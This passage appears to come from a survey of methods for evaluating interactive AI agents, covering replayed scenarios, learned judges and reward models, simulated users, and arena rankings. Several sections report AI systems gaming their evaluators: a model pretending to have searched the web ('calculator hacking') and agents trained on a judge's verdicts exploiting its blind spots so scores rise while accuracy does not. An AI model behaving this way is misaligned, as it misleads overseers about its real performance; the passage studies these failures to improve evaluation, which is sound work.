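recordings per agent. The repeats average out luck, and they also show how consistent an agent is. Succeeding in five out of ten attempts at every scenario is quite different from always succeeding at half the scenarios and always failing at the rest, though both give a score of 50%.

1,600 recordings of 160 scenarios contain less information than 1,600 different tasks. Suppose an agent scores 70% and the correlation between attempts at the same scenario is 0.5 (an invented figure). The design effect is then 5.5, the effective sample size falls to about 290, and the 95% interval widens from ±2.2 points to ±5.3. The wider interval applies when estimating how the agent would do on other scenarios of the same kind. When two agents attempt the same 160 scenarios, much of the variation in difficulty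 cancels out, so the suite is better for comparing agents than for estimating one agent's performance.

Scores by category can reveal differences that the total does not show. An agent without vision did reasonably well at answering questions but failed almost completely at physical tasks. It could presumably guess "yes" or "no" and knew which answers were common, and the overall score does not penalise guessing.

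### What a rank correlation of 0.81 means

DeepMind's team checked how well the ranking from each cheap test matched the ranking from live sessions.

| Test | Rank correlation with live evaluation |
|---|---|
| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 |
| Scripted probe tasks | 0.64 |
| Log probabilities of human actions | 0.46 |

The log probabilities are the prediction loss with the sign reversed, so higher is better. They were useful mainly for telling poor agents apart, because many of the good ones had almost the same value.

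Spearman's rank correlation compares each agent's position in two lists. Without ties, it is

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $d_i$ is the difference between agent $i$'s two positions. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and opposite orders give −1. For example, suppose live sessions rank five agents A, B, C, D, E and the replay test ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four agents are one place out, so the sum is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

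A rank correlation of 0.81 is good, but it doesn't show that the success rates agree. A test that took 20 points off every agent's success rate would still have a perfect rank correlation. The correlation also depends on how different the agents are. If a test always ranked five strong agents above five weak ones but ordered each group at random, its rank correlation would average 0.76, but it wouldn't help researchers choose between two strong agents.

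DeepMind's agents varied widely. One had no vision and another was trained on a sixteenth of the data, while others had improved architectures or more parameters. A good part of a test's correlation can come from distinguishing an agent without vision from the others.

The comparison also covered few agents, apparently 19, judging by the published p-values for the two weaker correlations. For 19 agents, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.56 to 0.92 for the suite's correlation and 0.26 to 0.85 for the probe tasks', so the suite's lead could be partly luck. Live scores are also noisy, and two rounds of live testing would probably rank some agents differently, so even an ideal replay test probably wouldn't reach a correlation of 1.

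Testing more agents of the same kind would not show whether the result applies to other kinds. Most of the 19 agents were variants of MIA, DeepMind's first Playhouse agent, and learned by imitating the same human recordings, so they probably made similar mistakes. DeepMind later trained an agent on the probe tasks, and it did badly on people's own instructions. Including a few agents like that one would have lowered the probe tasks' correlation. Replay could fail in a similar way with an agent that often asks for clarification. Live setters would answer its questions, but in the test suite it would wait for a reply until time ran out.

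### What replay saves

Evaluating an agent on the suite took less than a sixth of the human time of live evaluation. A live evaluation used about 183 hours of setters' time, so the suite took less than about 31 hours, or 69 seconds for each of the 1,600 recordings. That seems plausible for watching a short video at high speed, since a live setter needs time to look around, think of a task and wait for the agent.

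The team could also evaluate 5.5 times as many agents per month with 25% fewer people, or about 7.3 times as many per person (5.5 / 0.75). These figures exclude the work of choosing scenarios, which the team treats as a one-time effort, and the considerable engineering needed to restore saved states.

This made replay practical for everyday decisions. The team evaluated over 500 agents and attributes a 24% increase in its suite score to the improvements made during that work. Replay also works for agents that are too slow for a live game, because the simulation can wait for them.

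### What a recording cannot do

After the agent takes control, the setter in the test suite does nothing. This avoids the collisions of 2020, but the setter can't respond to the agent, even to point out a mistake. DeepMind's team considered splitting a conversation into several scenarios, each testing only the agent's next reply. Every turn would start from the recorded person's sensible behaviour, so the agent would never have to continue from its own previous mistake. An agent that gives a good reply nine times out of ten may look fine on such a test, but it has about a 35% chance of getting through ten turns without a mistake, if its mistakes are independent. Whether a mistake ruins the session depends on how well the agent and the person recover, which this test can't measure.

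The environment also has to return to exactly the recorded state at the moment of handover. This was hard in the Playhouse and is probably impractical outside a simulation.

A fixed set of scenarios also becomes less useful for comparing agents as they improve. Suppose two agents both always succeed at 120 of the 160 scenarios, and on the other 40 one succeeds 70% of the time and the other 60%. Their total scores are 92.5% and 90%. The 10-point difference on the harder scenarios shrinks to 2.5 points overall, and raters spend three quarters of their time on videos that don't help distinguish the agents. DeepMind's agents had already reached roughly the average participant's score on the first suite. Progress may also appear to stop if the scenarios that agents still fail are much harder than the rest, even though the agents are still getting better at tasks of medium difficulty.

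Frequent use of a test also inflates the best score. If a team tried 500 equally good agents whose true score was 70%, the best would score up to about 3.5 points higher by luck. A team that picks that agent and reports that score will overstate its progress. Running the agent again on new scenarios would correct this.

DeepMind planned to release new scenarios in numbered versions and to keep scoring agents on the old ones as well. It also suggested collecting scenarios from agents' failures, which is quick but can mislead. If researchers build a test from 100 failures of an agent that succeeds half the time at every task, the same agent will score about 50% when it tries again, which looks like a great improvement on zero. The team instead drew its second suite, the 162 challenging instructions in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,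 at random from sessions between people and agents. Unlike those in the first suite, these scenarios can begin in situations an agent had created, including ones a competent human solver would rarely get into.

### Replaying conversations with language models

Replay can be very simple for an agent that mainly talks. *Prototyping Multimodal GenAI Real-Time Agents with Counterfactual Replays and Hybrid Wizard-of-Oz* (2025) describes software that lets a designer open a recorded live session, go to any moment and ask a language model for a new reply. The designer rates the reply from one to five, changes the model's instructions and tries again. Since the test stops after one reply, nobody has to work out how the recorded user would have responded.

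OpenAI has used the same idea on a much larger scale to predict how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The conversations came from ordinary use, so the mix of tasks was close to what the new model would be given, at least until people learned to use it differently.

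Unlike DeepMind, OpenAI could compare its predictions with what happened after release, so it could check the rates as well as the order. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some misbehaviours are far more common than others whichever model is running, which makes a high correlation easier to get. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's predictions can also be compared with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The replays were more accurate than that assumption for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, though they were more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially.

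The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay environment and the real one. With a perfect replay environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Restoring the environment is therefore a problem for chatbots that use tools, as it was for DeepMind with rolling balls.

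### Restoring a computer instead of a room

Coding agents are promising for replay because they work on files, which are easier to copy than cups on a table. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes software that starts from a clean copy of the task's environment and repeats the recorded commands in order. After each command, it compares the output and the changed files with the record, and it discards the run at the first mismatch. If there is no mismatch before a chosen midpoint, a new attempt can start there with the recorded messages in the agent's memory. The restored states therefore match by these measures, but the method excludes tasks whose commands give different results each time, and those tasks may be harder for agents.

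*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) avoids reconstructing the session by saving the agent's memory, the environment and the conversation as it runs. A test can then resume from an important moment with several different user replies, which a language model writes. This works only for sessions run on a system that saves all three.

Records of ordinary use are less complete. A log may show the few files that an agent opened but not the rest of the user's project. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild the missing files and software, and checked the result by rerunning the original commands. Reviewers accepted 82.6% of the rebuilt workspaces. The average score was 0.9175, where 1 means that every command gave its original result. This is good enough for many tasks, but the new agent faces a different problem if the missing 8% includes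 the error message that the user was asking about.

Rerunning a command that depends on the outside world may be impossible or dangerous. An unreleased agent shouldn't send a real email just because the recorded one did. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate tool responses for about 120,000 internal coding sessions. When that model had no extra help, a second model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5% when the first model also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services. A rate of 50% would mean that the second model could not tell the sessions apart. The result is impressive, but a session that looks realistic can still contain a wrong answer from a tool.

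### Giving the recorded user a voice

A recorded user may write "don't commit that yet", telling the agent not to save its change to the project's history. The message makes no sense if a new agent hasn't committed anything. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the recorded user with a language model. The model reads notes on what the person wanted and when they spoke up, and after each of the agent's turns it either sends a message or stays silent.

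Only 109 of 11,260 recorded coding sessions, or about 1%, were suitable to become tasks. Reasons for excluding the rest included too little interaction, a private project, and reliance on passwords or live services. The chosen tasks have clear goals and checkable results, so an agent's score on them may be a poor guide to how it handles vague requests, which are common in real use and are where a person's reactions matter most.

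Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) found in *SWE-WhatIf* that this simulated user was often too passive. In 96% of its replays, it let the agent carry on at least once where the real user had stepped in, mostly because none of its notes fitted what the new agent was doing. Their own simulated user works from the real user's aims, what would satisfy each aim, and what would lead the user to mention it, so it objects to an early commit, for example, only if the new agent makes one.

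To test this, they replayed 89 sessions with two agents, one told to repeat whatever the real user had objected to and the other told to avoid it. With a realistic simulated user, the second agent should do better. It won 66% of comparisons when they used their own simulated user and 56% when they used the one from *SWE-Together*, which was not significantly better than chance. But in about half of its replays, their simulated user asked for work that the real user never wanted. It also ignores anything the real user never mentioned, so it won't complain if a new agent fills the code with unnecessary comments when the original agent did not.

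Kim and colleagues also ranked five language models using their replays and compared the result with Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' coding sessions. The two rankings ordered one of the ten possible pairs of models differently. The ranking published with *SWE-Together* differed from Agent Arena on two pairs. A difference of one pair is very little evidence that Kim and colleagues' newer method is better, though a random ordering of five models would match Agent Arena as closely as theirs did only about 4% of the time.

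A simulated user can also rank agents well even if it behaves unlike a real person. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as approving broken work or switching language. The checks used in four earlier studies detected at most six of them. None detected a simulated user that favoured one agent, although this bias changed the agents' scores and ranks. When the researchers replayed 351 real sessions with six simulated users, the simulated user whose results best matched the reference ranking of agents was not the one that behaved most like the original people.

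The people from the original sessions can sometimes check the replays themselves. In a study by Kim and colleagues, 16 users of coding agents each supplied one of their own sessions and read replays of it with three unnamed agents. They said that 49% of the simulated messages sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not. After reading the replays, 14 users changed their ranking of the agents. They were judging their own requests, as live setters do, whereas DeepMind's raters were not.

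An ageing set of tasks is now the easiest problem with replay to fix, at least for companies with a steady supply of new sessions. Shi and colleagues drew their 129 tasks from 20,000 sessions recorded in June and July 2026, and designed the process so that they could repeat it as people's requests changed. Williams and colleagues suspect that using only the latest conversations would have improved their predictions. But measuring progress after the tasks change requires running the old agent on the new tasks, as DeepMind did with the first SIMA, so the old agent must still be available.

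## Training models to predict human judgements

Replay saves the setter's time, but somebody still has to watch the videos. In 2020 DeepMind's group tried to automate that job by training a neural network to predict raters' verdicts. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* calls the network an evaluation model. It takes the setter's instruction and 32 frames from the solver's camera, evenly spaced from the instruction to the end of the episode, and outputs the probability that the solver succeeded.

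The training labels were raters' majority verdicts on physical tasks that human solvers had attempted. Training reduced the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions,

$$L = -\big[y\ln\hat{y} + (1-y)\ln(1-\hat{y})\big],$$

where $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted probability of success. Giving a probability of 0.9 to a real success costs 0.105, while giving it to a failure costs 2.30.

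Human solvers rarely failed, so a network could do well by predicting success every time. To prevent this, the group put equal numbers of successes and failures in each training batch. It also paired videos of successes with instructions from other episodes and trained the network to detect the mismatch. Without these pairs, the network might have learned to recognise competent movement without checking it against the instruction.

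On new episodes with human solvers, the network's balanced accuracy was 82.17%. On the best agent's episodes it was only 62.47%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. Additional human raters averaged 90.24% across people's and agents' episodes. Timing probably explains part of the network's drop. The training set contained only people's games, which ended soon after the solver succeeded. Agents ran for a fixed time, so an agent could put a robot on the bed and then wander for the rest of the video.

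The network did much better at predicting success rates. The group compared the network's predictions with raters' verdicts for many agents, from nearly random ones to the best, and found an R-squared of 0.923, meaning that a straight line accounted for 92.3% of the variation in success rates. An early version for questions, which also took the solver's reply as input, ranked the agents almost correctly but predicted too many successes. The group suspected that this version had too few failures to learn from.

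### Why a weak judge can still rank agents

Suppose an agent succeeds in a share $p$ of its episodes. A judge passes a share $t$ of the real successes (the true-positive rate) and a share $f$ of the failures (the false-positive rate). The success rate according to the judge is then

$$q = tp + f(1-p) = f + (t-f)\,p.$$

If $t$ and $f$ are the same for every agent and $t$ is larger than $f$, then $q$ rises with $p$. With enough episodes, the judge will then rank the agents correctly, even if it is wrong about many individual episodes.

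Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. An agent that succeeds 50% of the time scores 60% with this judge, and an agent that succeeds 70% of the time scores 72%. The judge ranks the two agents correctly but shrinks the gap between them from 20 points to 12. It overrates every agent with a true success rate below 75% and underrates every agent above that.

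The shrinkage factor, $t - f$, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. For DeepMind's best agent it was about 0.25, so a 10-point difference between two agents of that kind would be measured as 2.5 points. Detecting it would take about 16 times as many episodes as with a perfect judge. That is practical in a simulation if nobody has to watch the episodes.

Constant error rates can't fully explain DeepMind's result. They would produce a line with a slope of $t - f$, where $t$ and $f$ are the shares of successes and failures that the network passes. That slope is 1 only for a perfect judge, yet DeepMind's line had a slope close to 1, so the network's error rates must have varied from agent to agent. Raters gave the best agent a success rate of about 60% on physical tasks. To match that rate with a balanced accuracy of 62.47%, the network would have had to pass about 70% of the agent's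 successes and 45% of its failures. To match the raters on an agent that succeeds 2% of the time, it could have passed at most about 2% of the failures.

This makes sense if a very poor agent's failures are obvious while a good agent often fails by a small margin. The varying error rates helped by widening the range of agent performance. But the high R-squared may partly reflect how easy it is to tell a competent-looking agent from an incompetent-looking one, which doesn't help anyone choose between two good agents.

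A judge can also rank two agents in the wrong order if its error rates differ between them. Suppose agent A succeeds 70% of the time and agent B 50%, and the judge passes 90% of both agents' successes. It also passes 10% of A's failures, in which A stands still, and half of B's, in which B brings a toy similar to the one requested. A then scores 66% and B scores 70%. Running more episodes would make these scores more precise without correcting the order.

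### Correcting the judge's score

If researchers know the error rates, they can work backwards from the judge's score:

$$p = \frac{q-f}{t-f}.$$

Lee and colleagues estimate $t$ and $f$ from a sample of answers that people have also labelled. They need about 200 labelled answers to get a confidence interval less than 10 points wide when their example judge gives a raw score of 30% and the number of judged answers is practically unlimited.

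The correction can make a comparison less accurate if researchers apply one pair of error rates to agents that fail in different ways. In the invented example, using $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$ for both agents changes A's score from 66% to 60% and B's from 70% to 67%, so B's false lead grows from 4 points to 7.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. When one judge marked two language models' answers to biology questions, $t - f$ was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. For biology, a comparison using shared error rates ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring $t - f$ separately for each model before relying on any shared correction, though this requires some of the labelling that sharing was meant to avoid.

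In Fiedler's simulations, a method called PPI++ was more robust. It starts with the success rate in a sample of one agent's episodes that people have labelled. It then raises or lowers this figure according to whether the judge scores the agent's unlabelled episodes higher or lower than the labelled ones. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is less informative, so a poor judge does little to improve or distort the estimate.

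### Learning from progress within an episode

In 2022 DeepMind's team trained a reward model on the marks of progress and regression that raters had placed within episodes, since a judgement of a whole episode doesn't show which actions helped. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this model, a network that scores an agent's behaviour so that the agent can learn from the scores.

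The model adapts a 1952 method by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. They assumed that each option has a utility, $U$, and that people prefer option A to option B with probability $\sigma(U(A) - U(B))$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. DeepMind applied this to two moments of the same episode and called the result an inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model. A positive mark between two moments means the rater preferred the later one, and a negative mark means they preferred the earlier one.

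Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the network's utilities at an earlier and a later moment, each based on everything seen and said up to then. The loss for the pair is

$$L = \begin{cases} -\ln\sigma(u_2-u_1) & \text{if all marks in between are positive,}\\ -\ln\sigma(u_1-u_2) & \text{if all marks in between are negative,}\\ C\,(u_2-u_1)^2 & \text{if there are no marks in between.}\end{cases}$$

The utility should rise when the rater saw progress, fall when the rater saw a mistake, and otherwise stay about the same. The constant $C$ sets the weight of the last condition. Training skips pairs that have both a progress mark and a mistake mark between them. If the rater marked progress, the loss is 0.13 when the utility rises by 2 and 2.13 when it falls by 2.

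The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility, $U_{t+1} - U_t$. Over a whole episode, these rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial utility. An agent therefore can't gain reward by repeatedly picking up a duck and dropping it, as long as each drop lowers the utility by as much as each pick-up raises it.

In one example, a setter asked an agent to make a row of yellow fruits. The reward was positive when the agent picked up a yellow fruit and when it put the fruit on the floor, but negative when it grabbed a red one. A rater had marked the same moments the same way. In another episode, the team replaced the agent's correct answer to a question with wrong ones. The reward became negative, though less so for plausible answers than for nonsense.

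As in 2020, the team created extra failures. In a third of the training episodes, it replaced either the setter's instruction or the solver's words with text from another episode. The team also tried a network that predicted the raters' marks directly. An agent trained on those predictions did better than one trained only by imitation, but significantly worse than one trained with the Bradley–Terry model.

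### Scripted rewards and repeated rounds

To train the 2022 agent, the team started from one that had learned by imitation and let it practise with replayed setters. The agent received rewards from the model while it continued to learn from recordings of people. Live setters later judged the agent successful 89% of the time.

The agent that learned from scripted rewards did well on the six scripted probe tasks but poorly on the 162 challenging instructions from people. The agent trained on human judgements never received a reward from the checking programs, yet it beat the imitation agent on all six probe tasks and roughly doubled the imitation agent's success rate at positioning objects.

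The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two agents also practised on different instructions; one heard six templates, and the other heard whatever setters had said in the recordings. Scripted rewards might have worked much better if the team could have written checking programs for all the recorded instructions. Nobody knows how to write such programs, so the learned reward is still the better choice in practice.

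A reward model's training data show the mistakes of earlier agents, so its scores become less reliable as a new agent starts to behave differently. The team therefore tested a cycle of collecting sessions and retraining, using the prompt "Ask the agent to build a tower". Setters added their own details, such as which objects to use and where to build.

Raters marked the 55,000 episodes recorded with the imitation agent, and the team used these marked episodes to train a reward model and a new agent. For the second round, the team added the 66,000 episodes recorded with that new agent. Each round produced a better agent, and the agent from the second round beat the human score.

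Collecting 121,000 episodes at the usual five minutes each would take about 10,000 hours of setters' time, for one kind of task. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the second improvement came from watching the new agent and how much from having twice as much data. A third agent, trained on 121,000 episodes with the original agent, would have separated the two effects.

### Learning from feedback during the game

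A setter can also give feedback while the agent is acting, which removes the need for a rater or a reward model. Suhr and Artzi trained their agent this way in CerealBar, the card-collecting game. The setter could press a button to approve or disapprove at any time, and could cut short an attempt that was going badly.

The researchers had to work out which action each press referred to. They counted approval as +1 and disapproval as −1, allowed 0.2 seconds for the person's reaction, and added up the presses between the start of one action and the start of the next. The sign of the sum became the action's reward. This gave only 63.1% of actions a reward. People often wait to see where the agent is going before they react, so the researchers assigned each action without a reward the next one given within eight actions. This raised the share to 82.2%, and the error rate in a hand-checked sample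 stayed at about 7%.

Training makes approved actions more likely and disapproved ones less likely. The researchers multiply each change by

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}(a)$ is the probability that the agent gave to the action when it took it, and $\pi_{\text{new}}(a)$ is the probability that the agent in training gives to it now. Once a disapproved action has become very unlikely, the factor is close to zero, so old complaints don't keep distorting the agent.

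The table compares the first and last of 11 rounds. For the first row, experienced players watched animations of a random sample of 800 instructions per round and judged whether the agent had followed them.

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions followed correctly | 66.7% | 82.1% |
| Average game score | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Actions with positive feedback | 44.9% | 60.3% |
| Actions with negative feedback | 10.1% | 4.7% |
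| Instructions that the person cut short | 15.2% | 8.7% |
| Games in which the person agreed that the agent had completed every task | 27.7% | 59.8% |
| Instructions with unnecessary steps | 5.8% | 6.3% |

These later judgements matter because setters could have pressed the approval button more often during games out of habit. They indicate that the agent did follow more instructions, although about a fifth of the gain came from people adapting. Every fault became rarer except taking unnecessary steps, perhaps because people approve of an agent that reaches the right card and don't bother to complain about the route.

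The 11 rounds cost $15,944 for 46,573 instructions, or about 34 cents each. In a second experiment, Suhr and Artzi found that the feedback helped training roughly as much as the same number of demonstration games between two people. Negative feedback was useful too. By the fourth round, an agent trained without it followed 76.8% of instructions, compared with 81.0% for the standard version.

The method also worked with an agent that began with about a quarter of the usual demonstrations. It improved from 34.8% to 64.2% in five rounds, but people gave positive ratings to only 2% of their first-round games with it. Unpaid volunteers would probably have left before the agent improved.

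### A judge that uses the product first

When an agent builds software, a video of it at work may show little about the result. A game can have sensible code and still let the player's character fall through the floor. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, had a language model operate each application before a judge assessed it. The model looked at a screenshot, clicked or pressed keys, and repeated this for up to 30 steps. The judge then received the recording along with the code.

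The researchers tested this on 6,858 pairs of websites from Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes. Each user had asked two unnamed models for a website, spent between one and ten minutes with the results, and chosen one. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged from the code alone, it agreed with the user's choice 65.6% of the time. A single screenshot raised agreement to 67.6%, and the recording raised it to 69.1%. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, neither the screenshot nor the recording made a significant difference.

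The judge's 69.1% agreement with human votes is modest, since guessing would give 50%, but some of the disagreement must be a matter of taste, because two people who tried the same pair of websites wouldn't always choose the same one. Each pair has only one vote, so the data can't show how close the judge's agreement rate is to the rate at which people agree with each other.

Chi and colleagues also tested whether a judge could tell if particular features of a game worked, such as being able to stand on a platform. They took 412 such requirements from users' complaints and later confirmations, and people checked the labels.

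| | Code only | Code and interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Broken requirements identified | 63.0% | 71.1% |
| Working requirements identified | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Average of the two | 77.0% | 81.6% |

Almost all the improvement was in identifying broken features, the ones a user would notice, but the judge still missed 29% of them. The quality of the play also matters, because a model that can't get past the first level can't test whether the second one works. For judges trained to predict users' choices between games, replacing the recordings with those of a weaker model playing reduced agreement with users by about three points.

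### Training and testing on the same judge

An agent can raise its score $q$ by succeeding more often or by failing in ways that the judge misses. With the judge that passes 90% of successes and 30% of failures, an agent that succeeds half the time starts with a score of 60%. If training shifts its failures to a kind that the judge passes 80% of the time, its score rises to 85%, although it still succeeds half the time.

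*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that language models trained on the verdicts of small judges all eventually earned very high scores from those judges. A much larger model scored the same outputs, but its scores fell very low for models whose training judge did not reason before giving a verdict. Its scores for models trained with a reasoning judge peaked higher and declined less.

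Testing an agent on new tasks doesn't reveal whether it has learned to exploit the reward model if the same model scores those tasks. DeepMind's 2022 agent earned similar rewards on training and held-out episodes, which shows that it had not merely memorised particular rooms and instructions. But a trick that earns undeserved reward in one room would probably do so in another. The evidence that the agent had improved came from the people who set it tasks in live sessions and from the raters.

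*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* suggests using its evaluation model to choose training settings and perhaps to supply rewards directly. After either use, the model's scores would no longer be an independent test of the resulting agent. Choosing the best of a few settings gives an agent much less opportunity to exploit the model's errors than millions of training steps rewarded by the model, but both bias the scores upward.

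Chi and colleagues trained one website-building model on a judge that read code and another on a judge that used recordings. Each model scored higher on its own judge, so the researchers also compared measures that did not depend on either judge. The model trained on recordings produced working builds 88.5% of the time, versus 81.3% for the other, and wrote 35.7% less code. A separate automated judge preferred its websites to those of the untrained model, with a 6.7-percentage-point gain in win rate.

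A second judge may share the first one's blind spots. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhou (2026) in which models were trained on a judge's verdicts on maths problems. The judge passed their answers more and more often, but their accuracy stayed flat. Judges from other model families also accepted their wrong answers. In the paper's own experiments, tricks that worked on two of the training judges partly worked on an unrelated judge, but tricks that worked on another judge hardly worked on it.

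Having people label a small sample of episodes after training can reveal the problem. In 100 episodes from the hypothetical agent whose score rose from 60% to 85%, they would find about 50 failures. The judge would have passed about 40 of these, rather than the 15 expected from its original error rate.

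## Letting users compare two agents on their own tasks

A person who sees two attempts at the same task can often pick the better one without stating a standard of success, whereas raters and learned judges need some standard to score one attempt at a time. Platforms that collect such choices are called arenas, after Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes between anonymous answers.

A user submits a task, and the platform gives it to two unnamed agents. Both attempt the task under the same conditions. The user or another judge then picks the better attempt or declares a tie, and the platform shows which agent was which only afterwards.

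Giving two computer-operating agents the same conditions means copying the whole computer. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a platform where the user chooses Windows or Ubuntu and opens the files, programs and websites the task needs. In one example task, the agents must upload a CV from the desktop to the messaging program Slack and send it to a "Jobs" channel. The platform starts two identical virtual machines, and the agents work in parallel while the user watches both and compares the replays.

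Running two agents in parallel matters when the outside world changes. If one agent searches for a flight an hour after the other, a cheap fare may be gone. Kovuru and Jannu therefore formally require that both agents receive identical instructions, files, tools and time limits, start within a fixed interval of each other, and share nothing that either could alter. They also require fresh tasks. A task counts as contaminated if it existed before the later of the two agents' training cutoffs, because an agent might have trained on it. A task that starts running 45 seconds after someone wrote it meets this requirement unless it repeats an old one, so the design includes a check for near-duplicates. Kovuru and Jannu work for the lab that makes the platform, and they only specify the design, reporting no measurements from it.

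When agents are tested separately, users may give weaker agents easier tasks, which would skew the success rates. Comparing two agents on the same task avoids this problem, because the user writes the task before seeing either agent act. The same user also judges both agents, so a strict user is strict with both.

The result still depends on who takes part and what they ask. Suppose agent A wins 80% of comparisons on spreadsheet tasks and 30% on web searches. In a group of users whose tasks are half spreadsheets and half searches, A wins 55% overall and ranks above B. In a group where only a fifth of the tasks are spreadsheets, A wins 40% and ranks below B. Wang and colleagues found a similar shift when they split 1,000 of their users' tasks by whether they resembled those in OSWorld, a fixed benchmark for computer use. UI-TARS-1.5 ranked higher on the tasks that resembled OSWorld than on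 the others, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet led on both kinds. Most of the users were also paid, as 821 of the 1,058 came from Prolific, a marketplace for study participants.

Pairing also doesn't help a user who cannot tell whether the result is right.

### From votes to a ranking

Most arenas rank agents with the Bradley–Terry model, which DeepMind adapted to compare moments within one episode. Each agent has a strength $\theta$, and the probability that users prefer A to B is

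$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A}+e^{\theta_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}.$$

Only the difference between strengths matters. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with B. The odds are 60 to 40, so the estimated difference is

$$\theta_A-\theta_B = \ln\frac{60}{40} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41.$$

Its standard error, with $n$ comparisons and a win rate of $p$, is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{100 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}} \approx 0.20.$$

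The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.005 to 0.81, which corresponds to a win probability between 50% and 69%. A hundred votes are barely enough to conclude that A is better. If A had won 55% of the time, we would have needed about 400 votes to rule out an even match. Both calculations assume independent votes, so we would learn less from a hundred votes cast by five people.

Leaderboards usually multiply the strengths by 400/ln 10, or about 174, to get a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. A's lead of 0.41 becomes 70 points on this scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

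The model can also rank agents that users have never compared directly. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so A should beat C about 69% of the time. This works only if each agent's strength is roughly the same across tasks. If C is very good at tasks where A is weak, the prediction can be badly wrong.

A rating doesn't show how often an agent succeeds. Suppose users always prefer a success to a failure and otherwise choose at random. A's win rate is then

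$$\frac12 + \frac{s_A - s_B}{2},$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two success rates. A wins 60% of the time if the agents succeed at 90% and 70% of tasks, and also if they succeed at 30% and 10%. Someone deciding whether to use A at all would want to know which.

### Ties and double failures

Suppose that in 100 comparisons agent A wins 45, agent B wins 25, and users call the other 30 ties. Kovuru and Jannu count a tie as half a win for each side, which gives A 60 wins out of 100 and a lead of ln(60/40), or 0.41. Leaving the ties out gives A 45 wins out of 70 and a lead of ln(45/25), or 0.59. On the Elo scale, A leads by 70 points with the first method and 102 with the second. R. R. Davidson's 1970 extension of the Bradley-Terry model, which *RoboArena* uses, estimates how common ties are with a separate parameter. For two agents, it also gives a lead of 0.59.

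A vote that both agents failed is good evidence about whether either is useful, but not about which is better. Kovuru and Jannu record these votes separately, then count them as ties in the ranking. *BrowserArena* ignores them, because its researchers wanted users to choose the agent that had made more progress even when neither finished. Sun and colleagues record only a choice between the two analyses, so a user who finds both bad has to pick one or not vote.

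Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by also asking whether each agent completed the task correctly. Their top-ranked agent did so only 52% of the time, which readers could not have worked out from its rating of 1,167.

Studies that reuse arena votes may filter them further. Chi and colleagues removed ties and websites that failed to build before testing how well automated judges predicted users' choices. Their agreement figures therefore apply only when both websites worked and the user preferred one.

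### Whether other people would vote the same way

The participants in *BrowserArena*, who came from Prolific, had to avoid tasks that a chatbot or search results could answer. One participant asked for the last available train that day from Cardiff Central to Barry Docks. Another wanted to compare flight prices from Washington to Paris and to Kyoto. Two agents, each running on one of five language models, attempted each task. When both had finished, the participant saw each agent's answer and an animation of its browser.

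Excluding outages, logging faults and invalid responses left 109 of 213 responses, from 98 people. The top-rated agent ran on DeepSeek R1, the only one of the five models that could not process screenshots. But 109 votes average about 11 for each of the ten possible pairs, so R1's first place is weak evidence.

To see whether other people would agree, the researchers showed 25 of the comparisons to new participants and collected 165 votes. The new majority matched the original vote on 63.2% of tasks, and on 100% without ties and with a forced choice between the two agents. Agreement between individual participants rose from 57.6% to 83% without ties. Most of the disagreement was about whether one agent was better by enough to matter.

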